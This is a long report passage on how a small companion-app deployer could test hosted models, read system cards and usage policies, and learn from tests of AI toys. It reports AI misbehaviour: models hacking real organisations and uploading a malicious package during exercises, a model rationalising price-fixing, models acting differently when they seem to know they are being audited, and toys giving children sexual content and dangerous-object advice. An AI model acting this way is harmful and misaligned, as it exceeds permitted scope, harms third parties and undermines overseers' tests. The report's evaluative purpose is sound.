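OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some paying users objected that they preferred the old model's warmth, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users. Nairametrics (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman promised ample notice of any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate people's attachment to the model if the total includes free users, who couldn't choose it.

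Products built on GPT-4o lost it at different times. According to OpenAI, business customers' Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions) kept it until 3 April. Developers who used the alias chatgpt-4o-latest lost access on 17 February, after three months' notice. Those who had pinned one of the two surviving dated versions could keep their characters' manner for another eleven months.

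A forced move to a new model might make users safer, even if they miss the old Moss. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In CompanionSafe, GPT-4o mini was unsafe nearly ten times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, which, judging by its name, is a predecessor of GPT-6 Luna.

### Comparing a host's model with a trusted copy

If Lowtide pays a host to run an open-weight model, it can compare the host's outputs with those of a copy it trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same 25 prompts to the host and the trusted copy, about ten times each, and counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token.

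Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the host match at 14, and one from each match at 10. The distance between the two sources is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both were running the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be luck, the tester shuffles the replies to each prompt into two random groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ, though an identical model will also fail this test about 5% of the time.

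In simulations, the test typically detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) 77% of the time, but it detected the mildest compression much less often. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by as much as a different model would. A failed test doesn't show whether the host compressed the model, got a setting wrong or swapped it for another. All of Together AI's versions passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

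Honest hosts also differ, because they choose their own settings and sometimes add a system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that these prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest hosts for substituting another model. It proposes comparing which software tools a model uses, a method that would suit a coding assistant better than it would suit Moss.

A host can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The tester uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each of the host's replies is. A different temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes the whole batch more or less unlikely, so the test corrects for that before counting the replies that still look very unlikely.

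When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, API-TAIL caught it at least 69% of the time with 200 requests in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. Its false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any of 26 honest services. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues' method, caught none of this substitution in short replies once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate honest differences. API-TAIL also caught nothing in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test works only if the tester has the advertised model's weights.

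### Resellers of closed models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get access. They used fingerprinting, in which they asked each service a fixed set of questions and found the known model with the most similar answers. Of 24 services from three resellers, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. Two services sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

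The researchers also set up six services whose models they knew. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged honest services in 3% of trials and missed 5% of substitutions. Equality testing wrongly flagged them in 4.7% of trials and missed 18.7% of substitutions. Error rates on real resellers may well be higher, since four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a more expensive model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller has little reason to make that substitution.

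Resold models that passed the identity check could also perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. Lowtide can avoid most of these problems by buying from the developer or from a host that documents where it gets the model.

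### Watching for a change

Lowtide has no trusted copy of a closed model, but it can compare the model's current outputs with earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They asked for a one-token reply and the log probabilities of the leading candidates, which measure how likely the model was to choose each one. Changing the weights shifts these numbers even if the reply stays the same.

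The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per hosted model per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 models that OpenAI served. When the researchers asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

Checking one model's log probabilities every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs only text. The tester looks for prompts where the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, so that even a small change can alter how often each one appears.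 Both methods can detect a change, including one in the host's software, but they can't show whether Moss has got worse.

### Finding a model's parent

Lowtide may also want to confirm that the hobbyist's role-play model comes from the parent named on its label. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a model's outputs agree with those of a suspected parent more than unrelated models' outputs do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of their identifications of descendants were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of all the descendants. The largest model they tested had only four billion parameters, and the method requires the tester to have a parent in mind. Confirming the parent also wouldn't tell Lowtide what the hobbyist had added.

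Other methods have stricter requirements. *Stemma* (2026) needs the parent's scores for possible next tokens and assumes nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models memorizing later training examples better than earlier ones, so it needs the order of the parent's training data, which developers seldom publish.

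In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without saying that it had built it on Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered this within hours, without using statistics, by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and finding the model's name in the traffic. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees with the discovery, and quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes extensive further training on code.

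A customer that had ruled out Chinese models because of DeepSeek's censorship could have unknowingly bought one with Composer 2, and might have stayed unaware for much longer if the model's name hadn't been visible in the traffic. None of this suggests that Composer 2 inherited anything harmful.

### A routine for five people

Lowtide should pin every model it can, including the judge model, and save the model's full name, host, prompt, settings and date with each test result. It can then test on three schedules:

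1. Every day, a script runs one of the cheap change checks and looks for a shutdown date, which OpenAI includes in the model list that programs can request.
2. Every month, and whenever the daily check finds a change, Lowtide runs 300 short conversations, ten for each of its thirty expectations.
3. Before switching model, host or prompt, it runs the long conversations on both the old and new versions, and staff compare a sample without knowing which is which.

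At the prices assumed earlier, 300 conversations of fifteen exchanges would cost about $65, compared with $1,000 for sixty exchanges. If Moss normally fails in 2% of the short ones, Lowtide should expect about six failures a month. An alarm set at twelve would go off by chance in about 2% of runs, or roughly once every four years. It would catch a tripling of the failure rate about 95% of the time, but a doubling only about half the time. (This assumes that failures are independent, which repeated scenarios make doubtful.)

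Lowtide has to compare the old and new models before the old one is shut down, because afterward it will have only the old model's saved transcripts. The judge will also be retired one day. If Lowtide keeps a hundred transcripts that its staff have scored, it can have the new judge score them again to find out whether Moss has changed or only the scoring has.

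## What do upstream developers tell deployers about how their models behave?

Lowtide's staff had to think up their thirty expectations for Moss themselves. The upstream developer has already run thousands of tests on the same model, and its published results could show Lowtide where to look first. But developers write for many kinds of readers, few of whom run a companion app.

### From model cards to system cards

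*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that every trained model come with a short document, called a model card, that gives the model's intended uses, its data, and its test results broken down by conditions and groups of people. The breakdown matters because a program that detects smiles in photographs, one of the paper's two examples, could do well on average and still misjudge older men.

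Leading developers now publish system cards, which describe a model and its safeguards and can run to hundreds of pages. Their length varies by company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" and finds OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" by comparison. A page or two can cover a model that does one job, such as detecting smiles, but no document can list every condition a foundation model will operate under, because companies use it for thousands of jobs.

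Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Two days later, Anthropic corrected several figures and revised the description of one set of safeguards. Lowtide should save a copy of the version it relied on.

### What a deployer may change

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024, ranks instructions by who gives them. Neither deployers nor users can override OpenAI's "root" rules. A deployer's instructions outrank a user's, and either can change defaults such as tone. Lowtide can therefore make Moss gruff or stop him from discussing politics. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section on respecting people's real-world ties. Under this section, a model should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance,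 even if the user sees the model as a companion. Lowtide has no authority to relax that rule in its prompt.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly lets a deployer give Claude another name and personality, restrict the subjects it discusses, and change many of its defaults. The deployer can't instruct Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, withhold basic safety information when a life is at risk, or manipulate users against their own interests. A few "hard constraints", such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, apply regardless of anyone's instructions.

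OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies intend their models to behave. The Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. The constitution was written for Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Lowtide can use such a document to learn what it may ask for and what its supplier would regard as a fault, but it needs test results to find out how often the fault occurs.

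### Reading a system card for Moss

Suppose Lowtide is considering Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from the same month. Each has a system card, and Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries of the cards on its Transparency Hub. Much of this material covers biological weapons, hacking and automated research, which have little to do with Moss, the lighthouse keeper. The table lists the relevant findings from the summaries and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

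| Lowtide's question | What Anthropic reports | What Lowtide still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model flatter users or agree too readily? | Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5, in about 4,100 simulated sessions covering many behaviours | How often it would flatter as a warm character |
| Does it stand by what it believes under pressure? | Sonnet 5.5 did so more often than Opus 5.5 but less often than Sonnet 5 | Whether sadness works as a form of pressure |
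| How does it treat users in distress? | Opus 5.5 had results on mental health comparable to Opus 5's | Whether Opus 5 was good enough for a companion |
| Does it encourage disordered eating? | Through the API, 95.64% of Opus 5.5's replies to risky single requests were harmless, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5 | What happens when a user returns to the subject every evening |

Only the last row gives a rate, which means about one reply in 23 was not harmless. The other rows compare one Claude model with another. Anthropic explains that its scores for flattery and similar behaviours are most useful for such comparisons, because it scored every session, including those where the behaviour was unlikely to come up. Lowtide can therefore use these scores to choose between Claude models, but not to estimate how many of Moss's conversations will go wrong or to compare Claude with another company's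 model.

Lowtide also has to read more than the announcement. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that the new model matched or improved on Sonnet 5 on most measures in its main alignment audit. The worse result on honesty under pressure is in the card's summary. That result could matter more than the overall improvement for a companion whose users may want him to agree with them about their heart tablets.

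Even a comparison between two Claude models may not hold once Lowtide adds its own prompt. Anthropic tested how often its models acknowledged other points of view when answering political questions. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5.5 did so in 41.4% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 45.7%. With the prompt Anthropic uses on its own website, which asks for even-handedness, the figures were 60.2% and 52.9%. Since that prompt reversed the models' order on this measure, Moss's prompt might reverse it on flattery.

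Lowtide would also want to know how the model behaves as a companion character, over an hour's conversation, in Portuguese, and after fine-tuning. The Sonnet 5.5 summary gives no separate figures for any of these, so Lowtide would have to search the full card. No card could report results for Moss, because only Lowtide has his prompt. But a developer could test a dozen typical personas and publish the range of results, much as the CompanionSafe team did from outside.

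There is also some doubt about what the simulated sessions measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model the best performer so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. For a later card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activations to look for awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), that card reports that Opus 5.5 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 36% of audit transcripts, compared with 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. The post objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect. Without such an estimate, Lowtide can't tell how far customers' conversations would differ from the audited ones.

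### Findings that arrive after release

Sometimes the result a deployer needs doesn't exist yet when the system card comes out. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote in the card that it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. Companies that built companions on GPT-5 at launch had to wait more than two months for baseline results on the original model, which OpenAI published on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The results included a new test for emotional reliance, which a companion company would probably look up first. By then OpenAI had already updated ChatGPT's default model, and it reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in this area by 65% to 80%.

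Anthropic's handling of its hacking incidents is a more serious example. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. (UK AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 was separate.) The prompts described the exercises as cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

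In a longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic revised that explanation and added a fourth incident. It now attributes the models' behaviour to two dispositions, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and recklessness means that it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic recreated key features of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

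Anthropic had described milder forms of both dispositions in earlier system cards. In a business simulation, for instance, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to join in. A careful reader could have known that the disposition existed, but not how strong it could become. Anthropic had not discovered that in its pre-release audits either. None of its earlier security exercises had combined mixed evidence about whether the exercise was real with a task that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

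The assessment also describes a training decision that probably made the problem worse. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that included impossible tasks, where only accepting failure earned a reward. Another version, trained without these exercises, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar judgement when it released the flattering GPT-4o.

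Moss can't upload software, and Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. But three months passed between the Mythos 5 card and the explanation. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from models behaving in unintended ways from very low to low, citing the disclosed incidents. It is setting up a regular process for publishing findings that go beyond its system cards, with criteria for what to report and when. Lowtide could have its daily script check for those notices.

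### How much developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than many of their competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025), the most recent edition, gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their main model. It found that the companies fell into three groups.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
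| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The overall average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because they changed many of the 100 indicators and added companies they had not scored before. Six companies, including Anthropic, also left the researchers to gather the information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

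The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. The gap in training data is serious for Lowtide because a disposition can originate there. Companies disclosed more about their tests, but often too little about the methods for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on those questions may do better on the test than it would with customers.

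Choosing an open-weight model doesn't solve this problem. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 on the index. A high score doesn't make a model suitable for Moss either, because the index gives credit for disclosing energy use as well as behaviour. The scores also date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports scores for models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, all of which now have successors.

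It may become harder for small companies to learn what happens after a model is released. In Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya assess how well 13 organisations publicly document their models' effects. They find uneven progress and warn that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on confidential disclosure. A regulator may learn from an incident report that a five-person company probably won't see.

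### What gets lost along the chain

If Lowtide chooses the hobbyist's role-play model, it first reads the hobbyist's documentation. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and traced families of models from parent to derivative. Model cards tended to get shorter with each generation and to contain more template and automatically generated text. The languages listed also tended to narrow from many towards English alone.

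Licences also tended to move from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards "copyleft" terms, which require people to share their own versions on the same conditions. These changes often violated the parent's licence. A permissive label on the hobbyist's page therefore doesn't prove that Lowtide may use the model commercially or ignore the original developer's restrictions. Lowtide also needs to read the parent's card and licence, which it can do only if it knows which model the parent is.

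Information can also become less accurate even when every company passes it on in good faith. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Supply Chains* for numerical explanations of a model's decisions. Suppose one company scores CVs and a second company's hiring tool uses the scores. An extra year of experience adds 2 points to the score, and each point adds 3 to the tool's rating. The second company multiplies these and tells an applicant that a year is worth 6 rating points.

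If both companies overestimate their figures by 10%, the applicant gets an answer of 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high. If five companies in a row make the same mistake, the answer is 61% too high.

Real estimates err in both directions, so Hopkins and colleagues work with the average squared error. For a line of *d* companies, they prove that, under certain assumptions:

error at the end ≤ C^(*d* − 1) × error at the start + K × (1 + C + … + C^(*d* − 2))

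C and K are constants that depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy each company's estimate is. If C is greater than 1, the possible error grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The researchers also ran simulations with small neural networks, in which each model could draw on several others. As the chain got longer or wider, the combined explanations differed more from ones calculated from the whole system at once. Someone who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

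These were toy models with artificial data, and the theorem applies to numbers, not prose. A company can copy a model card word for word without adding any error. In Moss's case, an exact copy could still mislead because the hobbyist changed the model after the original developer tested it. The changed model may be much less safe than its parent, as was one of the models Han and Takahashi examined.

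### The case for telling deployers more

A developer can run a test once and share the result with every company that uses the model. At the prices assumed earlier, a thousand deployers running Lowtide's long conversations would spend about $1 million in total and mostly find the same habits. The developer is also the only party that can connect a habit to the training that caused it, as OpenAI eventually did with the goblins.

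Developers can argue that some of this information is commercially valuable. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A competitor could learn from those details, but it would learn much less from a statement that the model agrees with sad users more often than cheerful ones, which is the kind of fact Lowtide needs. Developers might more plausibly worry that publishing their models' failures will make them look worse than competitors who stay quiet. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five landed in the middle of their index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one. Rules that apply to every supplier would reduce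 the disadvantage of disclosing failures, and EU law already requires developers to provide some documentation to companies that build on their models.

Disclosure could also help people misuse a model. A list of the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and with a companion like Moss, the attacker may be a user who wants him to say something he shouldn't. This risk justifies withholding some prompts and details of filters, but it is a poor reason to withhold failure rates or the broad conditions under which failures become more common. Anthropic even published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack so that other researchers could study it.

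Long reports are a problem for a company with five staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 65 pages on misalignment alone. Summaries help, but they have to leave things out. Anthropic's summary for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while its summary for Haiku 5.5, released weeks later, covers elections and the safety of agents. Lowtide couldn't use these summaries to compare the two models on flattery. If developers answered the same questions for every model, comparison would be easier, and a machine-readable format would let Lowtide's software do it.

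The hardest objection to answer is that developers often don't know. In the same risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility of undiscovered "context-dependent misalignment", a harmful kind of conditional disposition, as a limitation of its assessment. No disclosure rule could have made the company publish the severity of Mythos 5's recklessness in June, because the company had not yet discovered how severe it was. But a developer does know what it has tested, which is why OpenAI's remark that its tests for emotional distress needed work was useful. If a developer also stated that it had tested no companion personas, or no conversation longer than twenty turns, it would give away very little, and Lowtide would know what to test in its two weeks.

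## What do usage policies require, and what did the cases of AI toys show?

When Lowtide signs up for a model, it accepts the supplier's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may use the model for. These rules leave most of the work of protecting users to the deployer. Since 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has been testing how well this works by buying AI toys and talking to them.

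### What the suppliers' terms require

The table compares terms in force in November 2025, when PIRG published its first tests of AI toys. The first three rows cover suppliers that sell access to their models, and the fourth covers Meta's licence for Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download.

| Supplier | Products for children | Telling users that they are talking to AI | Safeguards the deployer must add |
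|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | No passing off output as human work | Must keep unsuitable content from minors, by whatever method it chooses |
| Anthropic | Allowed with extra safeguards | Required at the start of each chat | For minors, measures such as age checks, filtering and monitoring |
| Google (Gemini API) | Forbidden if under-18s are likely to use them | No deceptive claims that a human made the output | No safeguard makes a children's product acceptable |
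| Meta (Llama 3.3) | Allowed, with age checks where the law requires them | No presenting output as human work | Must tell users about known dangers |

Google's rule could affect companies that have never thought of selling to children. If Moss became popular with teenagers, a version of him built on Gemini might break the terms even though Lowtide meant him for adults.

OpenAI's position is harder to follow. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy safety report, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) asked the company about other firms using its models in children's products. OpenAI referred them to its usage policies, which require customers to "keep minors safe", and confirmed that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. Yet the toy company Curio, which lists OpenAI among the firms that may receive a child's data, sells toys for children aged three and over. Murray and colleagues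 reasonably ask why OpenAI lets other companies offer young children something it won't offer them itself.

None of the four sets of terms banned AI companions outright. Anthropic's policy banned erotic chat, which matters to a company that wants to build romantic partners on Claude. For Moss, the more important rules are the Model Spec's ban on encouraging isolation and the Claude constitution's ban on denying being an AI. Meta's licence has no equivalent of these rules, and a company that downloads Llama can train it to encourage isolation or deny being an AI.

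Meta's requirement to disclose "known dangers" also does little about hidden dispositions. Lowtide can't warn users about a habit it hasn't found, and the requirement gives it no reason to look. A company that tests thoroughly ends up with more to disclose than one that doesn't test.

### How suppliers enforce their terms

A supplier that sells access to a model can question customers when they sign up, scan their traffic for violations and close their accounts. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity on its services and gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toy makers must use those tools, or whether any toy makers do.

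A company that OpenAI suspends for breaking its rules can lose access immediately, without the notice that comes before a model's retirement. If Moss ran on a single rented model, he would stop responding immediately. Lowtide therefore needs a second model that it has already tested with Moss's prompt, even if it never expects to break a rule.

When a company downloads a model, the model's developer can't cut off access by closing an account. Meta can end its licence with a company that breaks the terms, and the company must then delete its copies, but any copies it keeps will still work. Meta doesn't see the conversations, so it would first have to learn about the breach from someone else, and then perhaps go to court. If a hosting service runs the model, Meta could ask the host to stop, but the deployer could move to another host or to its own machines. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT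 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for, so a harmful product built on R1 might not break any terms.

Suppliers' terms can also hinder people who test safeguards. In written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Torney (2025) of the children's group Common Sense Media points out that Meta forbids users to override its safety filters. Character.AI forbids users to misrepresent their affiliation or evade technical measures, and Torney argues that researchers have to do both when they pose as teenagers to test the protections for that age group. Google's broad ban on misleading activities could also hinder such tests.

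### Four toys in November 2025

PIRG bought four toys for its 2025 report. Kumma was a $99 teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy. Curio's Grok was a stuffed rocket (unrelated to xAI's model of the same name), and Miko 3 was a small robot with a screen for a face. The fourth, Robot MINI, couldn't stay online long enough to test.

The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence. They raised the adult subjects early in some conversations and also during longer conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

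| Toy | Dangerous objects | Adult subjects in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, on GPT-4o | Told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex in detail and brought up new sexual topics itself |
| Curio's Grok | Refused most questions, but told them where to find plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Refused most questions, but told them where to find plastic bags and matches | Kept too little of the conversation for anyone to lead it on gradually |

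All three toys usually dodged adult subjects at first, although Kumma tended to give some information before changing the subject. Kumma gave its worst answers later. In one conversation, a researcher talked about Peppa Pig and ideas for a date before using the word "kink". The bear explained the term, listed varieties and asked which sounded most fun. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a young child is unlikely to use that word. Their stronger complaint is that Kumma kept escalating and added ideas that the researcher hadn't mentioned.

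Miko 3's protection seems to have been partly an accident of its poor memory. When a researcher told the robot that his favourite colour was blue and then asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer. Users can't lead a toy step by step towards a forbidden subject if it doesn't retain the previous step. A manufacturer that improved the robot's memory would need to repeat all its safety tests.

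Kumma's owners could also choose a different model through a website. When the researchers switched the bear to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and asked how to light a match, it gave four numbered steps in a kindly tone, then warned against playing with matches alone.

Kumma failed on both models, in different ways. But the report describes the long sexual conversations only for GPT-4o and the match-lighting instructions only for Mistral's model. It doesn't give both models' answers to the same questions, so we can't conclude that Mistral's model was safer on sexual topics or that OpenAI's was safer on fire.

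### The suspension, and Kumma's return

The report came out on 13 November. About a week later, OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that it had suspended FoloToy. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys. It later resumed selling Kumma, and PIRG reported that the company had changed the bear after an internal safety audit (Combs, 2025, *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns*). Curio, whose rocket had done much better, said it was working on PIRG's concerns and monitored its toys' conversations, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*.

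OpenAI has scanning software, but as far as the public record goes, it acted after a consumer group had bought the bear and published the transcripts. Part of the difficulty may be that the supplier can't tell from the text alone who is talking. An adult who asks where people usually keep their kitchen knives is probably unpacking after a move, but the same question is alarming when it comes through a teddy bear. The easiest way for the supplier to find out is to ask its customer what the customer is building.

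In December, PIRG tested more toys. One of them, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, also talked about sex. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a news story from that month, reports that OpenAI denied having any direct relationship with Alilo. This leaves open whether the bunny used an OpenAI model. If it did, perhaps through a reseller, OpenAI could not simply suspend Alilo's account, because Alilo didn't have one.

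Other testers also found problems in toys that had looked fairly safe. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children, and rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". Its testers may have applied a stricter standard than PIRG's, so the two sets of results don't show that Miko 3 had got worse.

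### Signing up to build a bear

PIRG then looked at what suppliers ask new customers, and R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published the results in March 2026 as *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*. According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, they tried the sign-up process at five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, but nothing of substance about the planned product. Only Anthropic asked how the applicants would use its models and whether the product was for minors.

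Once they had access, the researchers used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear. Each took less than 15 minutes.

Anthropic's question is a weak barrier because an applicant can lie. But it alerts honest companies that answer yes to the extra rules, and a company that lies can't later plead ignorance. The answers would also give the supplier a list of products to check. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who planned to make something for children. Asking takes the supplier almost no work. Checking the answers would take more, but a supplier could begin with the customers who had said yes.

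Strict rules also need enforcement. Google prohibits the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose makers claimed to use Gemini. The researchers had no evidence beyond these claims. The earlier tests of resellers showed that the name on a model isn't always accurate, and a toy maker has an obvious reason to advertise a famous one.

FoloToy's access to OpenAI's models was also unclear. The company still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI maintained that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore relays several possible explanations. FoloToy might have lied about the model, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. GPT-5.1 isn't one of those, so the label would still have been wrong in that last case. FoloToy could also have bought access from a reseller. OpenAI did not clear this up, although,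 unlike parents, it could have searched its own records.

OpenAI replied that it has strict policies to protect minors, applies them to every developer, acts on violations it finds, and runs classifiers, which are programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. All of that may be true, but it doesn't address PIRG's complaint that suppliers unknowingly take on children's products. In a letter to the group's supporters, Park (2026), PIRG's president, objected to AI companies handing child safety to "third-party companies we know nothing about".

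### Seven toys in November 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next report, *Trouble in Toyland 2026*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma had improved and now cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones.

Alilo's bunny failed for a second year. Alilo sells it for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. The toy again gave sexually explicit answers, and it told researchers where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. After the first failure, Alilo had told NBC News that it was carrying out "a rigorous and detailed review". PIRG concluded that whatever the company had changed was not enough.

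A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs did about as badly. It listed ten places to look for knives, explained how to light a match and talked about sex. The filters in both the panda and the bunny became less reliable as the conversation went on.

Other faults had nothing to do with the choice of language model. Curio's rocket and the Kamomo, a robotic pet from Ropet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The Kamomo also took photographs of a researcher in a mode that Ropet claims prevents this.

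On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests had shown them to be safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13. By listing two ages, a seller can market a toy to parents of young children and still cite the higher age if a model supplier objects.

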